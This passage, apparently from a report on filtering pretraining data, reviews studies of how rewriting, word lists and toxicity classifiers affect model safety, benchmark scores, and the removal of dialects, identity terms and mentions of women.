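A developer can also keep the subject matter but change how the text presents it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data. They had a language model rewrite documents with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the content is harmful. They turned the worst documents into dialogues in which a speaker refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues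 into short moral lessons.

All the models then received the same chat and safety training, after which they complied with almost no harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, and the models differed once the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful requests that worked after the maths training, without a trigger. Each row from the third down adds something to the row above.

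| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average of nine benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Only documents scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| + rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – | – |
| + moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Deleting all the unsafe text from the training data made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten documents lowered attack success by about ten points. The later gains from adding refusal dialogues are less surprising, because those dialogues train the model directly on the behavior being tested.

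The researchers reduced attack success the most by inserting a warning marker throughout unsafe passages during pretraining, then having the model avoid continuations where it predicted the marker would come next. Attack success fell to about 8%, but it stayed at around 30% when they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning.

Average benchmark scores barely changed, but rewriting may lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, the original web page is about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a mother explains lynching to her child, and the published excerpt doesn't mention Duluth or 1920. The two-point drop on TriviaQA is consistent with a loss of facts but too small to prove it.

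Li and colleagues disagree with Maini and colleagues about whether a model should read raw abuse without any comment. Both groups agree that a model trained only on clean text is harder to make safe afterwards, and that a model needs to know what harmful text is before post-training can suppress it. Longpre and colleagues' results on recognising toxicity also support this. But all three studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and a much larger model might learn what toxic text is from the small amount that every filter misses. Missing knowledge also doesn't always make refusals harder to teach, since Rathi and Radford's token-level filtering of medical text made them easier to teach.

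### Whose text a word list removes

The original version of C4 excluded every document that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed 7.6% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed. Longer documents have more chances to contain a listed word, so a list of political keywords would also remove them disproportionately.

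The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were mostly sexual. Others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents containing words for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "lesbian", were more likely to be removed than documents containing other identity terms. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that used these two words and judged 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

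The list also removed some dialects of English far more often than others.

| Most likely dialect | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

African American English was already rare in the data. It accounts for 0.07% of the filtered corpus, or about 255,000 documents, so the list removed roughly 185,000 others. These figures depend on a program that was trained on tweets to classify dialects, and it may misclassify web pages. If it tends to label crude or informal writing as African American English, the true gap is smaller, but error is unlikely to explain all of a gap this large. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

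### A news report, a court ruling and an abusive post

Suppose a passenger shouts a racist slur at a tram driver. A newspaper quotes the slur once in a 600-word report. A court later convicts the passenger, and its 8,000-word ruling quotes the slur six times. Someone else writes an 80-word forum post that repeats it five times as abuse. The table shows what three keyword rules would do with these texts.

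| Document | Remove if the slur appears at all | Remove if it appears twice or more | Remove if it is over 1% of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Court ruling | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Abusive post | Removed | Removed | Removed |

C4 used the first rule, which deletes all three. The third rule gets these cases right, but it would keep a racist essay that contains no slurs and delete a short, friendly message in which members of the insulted group use a slur among themselves.

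A classifier can take the surrounding words into account. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, trained one to sort web pages into safe, "topical" and toxic. Topical pages discuss something harmful without promoting it, so the news report and the ruling should stay. The classifier had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages overall, but 0.59 and 0.44 for hate and violence. Most of its false positives were pages that reported a harmful act or statement, like the story about the tram driver.

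Long documents remain a problem for some classifiers. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective, they split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. With that method, one quoted outburst could get an entire court ruling removed, much as a single word can when filtering with a word list.

Pages that discuss hate or violence are also far more common than pages that promote it, at least in C4, where Mendu and colleagues estimate the shares at 2.8% and 0.3%. If a filter caught 44% of the pages that promote it and wrongly flagged just 5% of the pages that discuss it, it would delete slightly more discussions than pages promoting hate or violence.

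A classifier still removes less text than a word list for a similar reduction in toxic output. In Longpre and colleagues' experiment, filtering with the Perspective classifier at a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output by 23.8% and removed 14% of the data, while the word list reduced toxic output by 25.6% and removed 21% of the data.

### Mentions of women, and what developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at the people a text mentions instead of the dialect it uses. They linked names in web pages to a database of 10.8 million people and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They divided the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes some ethnic minorities in Western countries.

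| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |

The word list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, and for Dolma's classifier the ratio was two to three. Some of this difference was intended, because the occupation removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor. Perspective's removal rates hardly differed between the groups, but it also removed very little. The quality classifier removed more mentions of men than of women. It could not replace a toxicity filter, because it kept over 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged.

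Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check for such gaps. Of the 37 models and model families that Stranisci and Hardmeier list, ten, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, have reports that mention no filtering of harmful text. Another four mention only a safety policy. Six describe a toxicity classifier, a word rule or a list of blocked addresses, but Google's report on Gemma covers the subject in about two sentences. Stranisci and Hardmeier call Dolma's developers a notable exception because they tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English.
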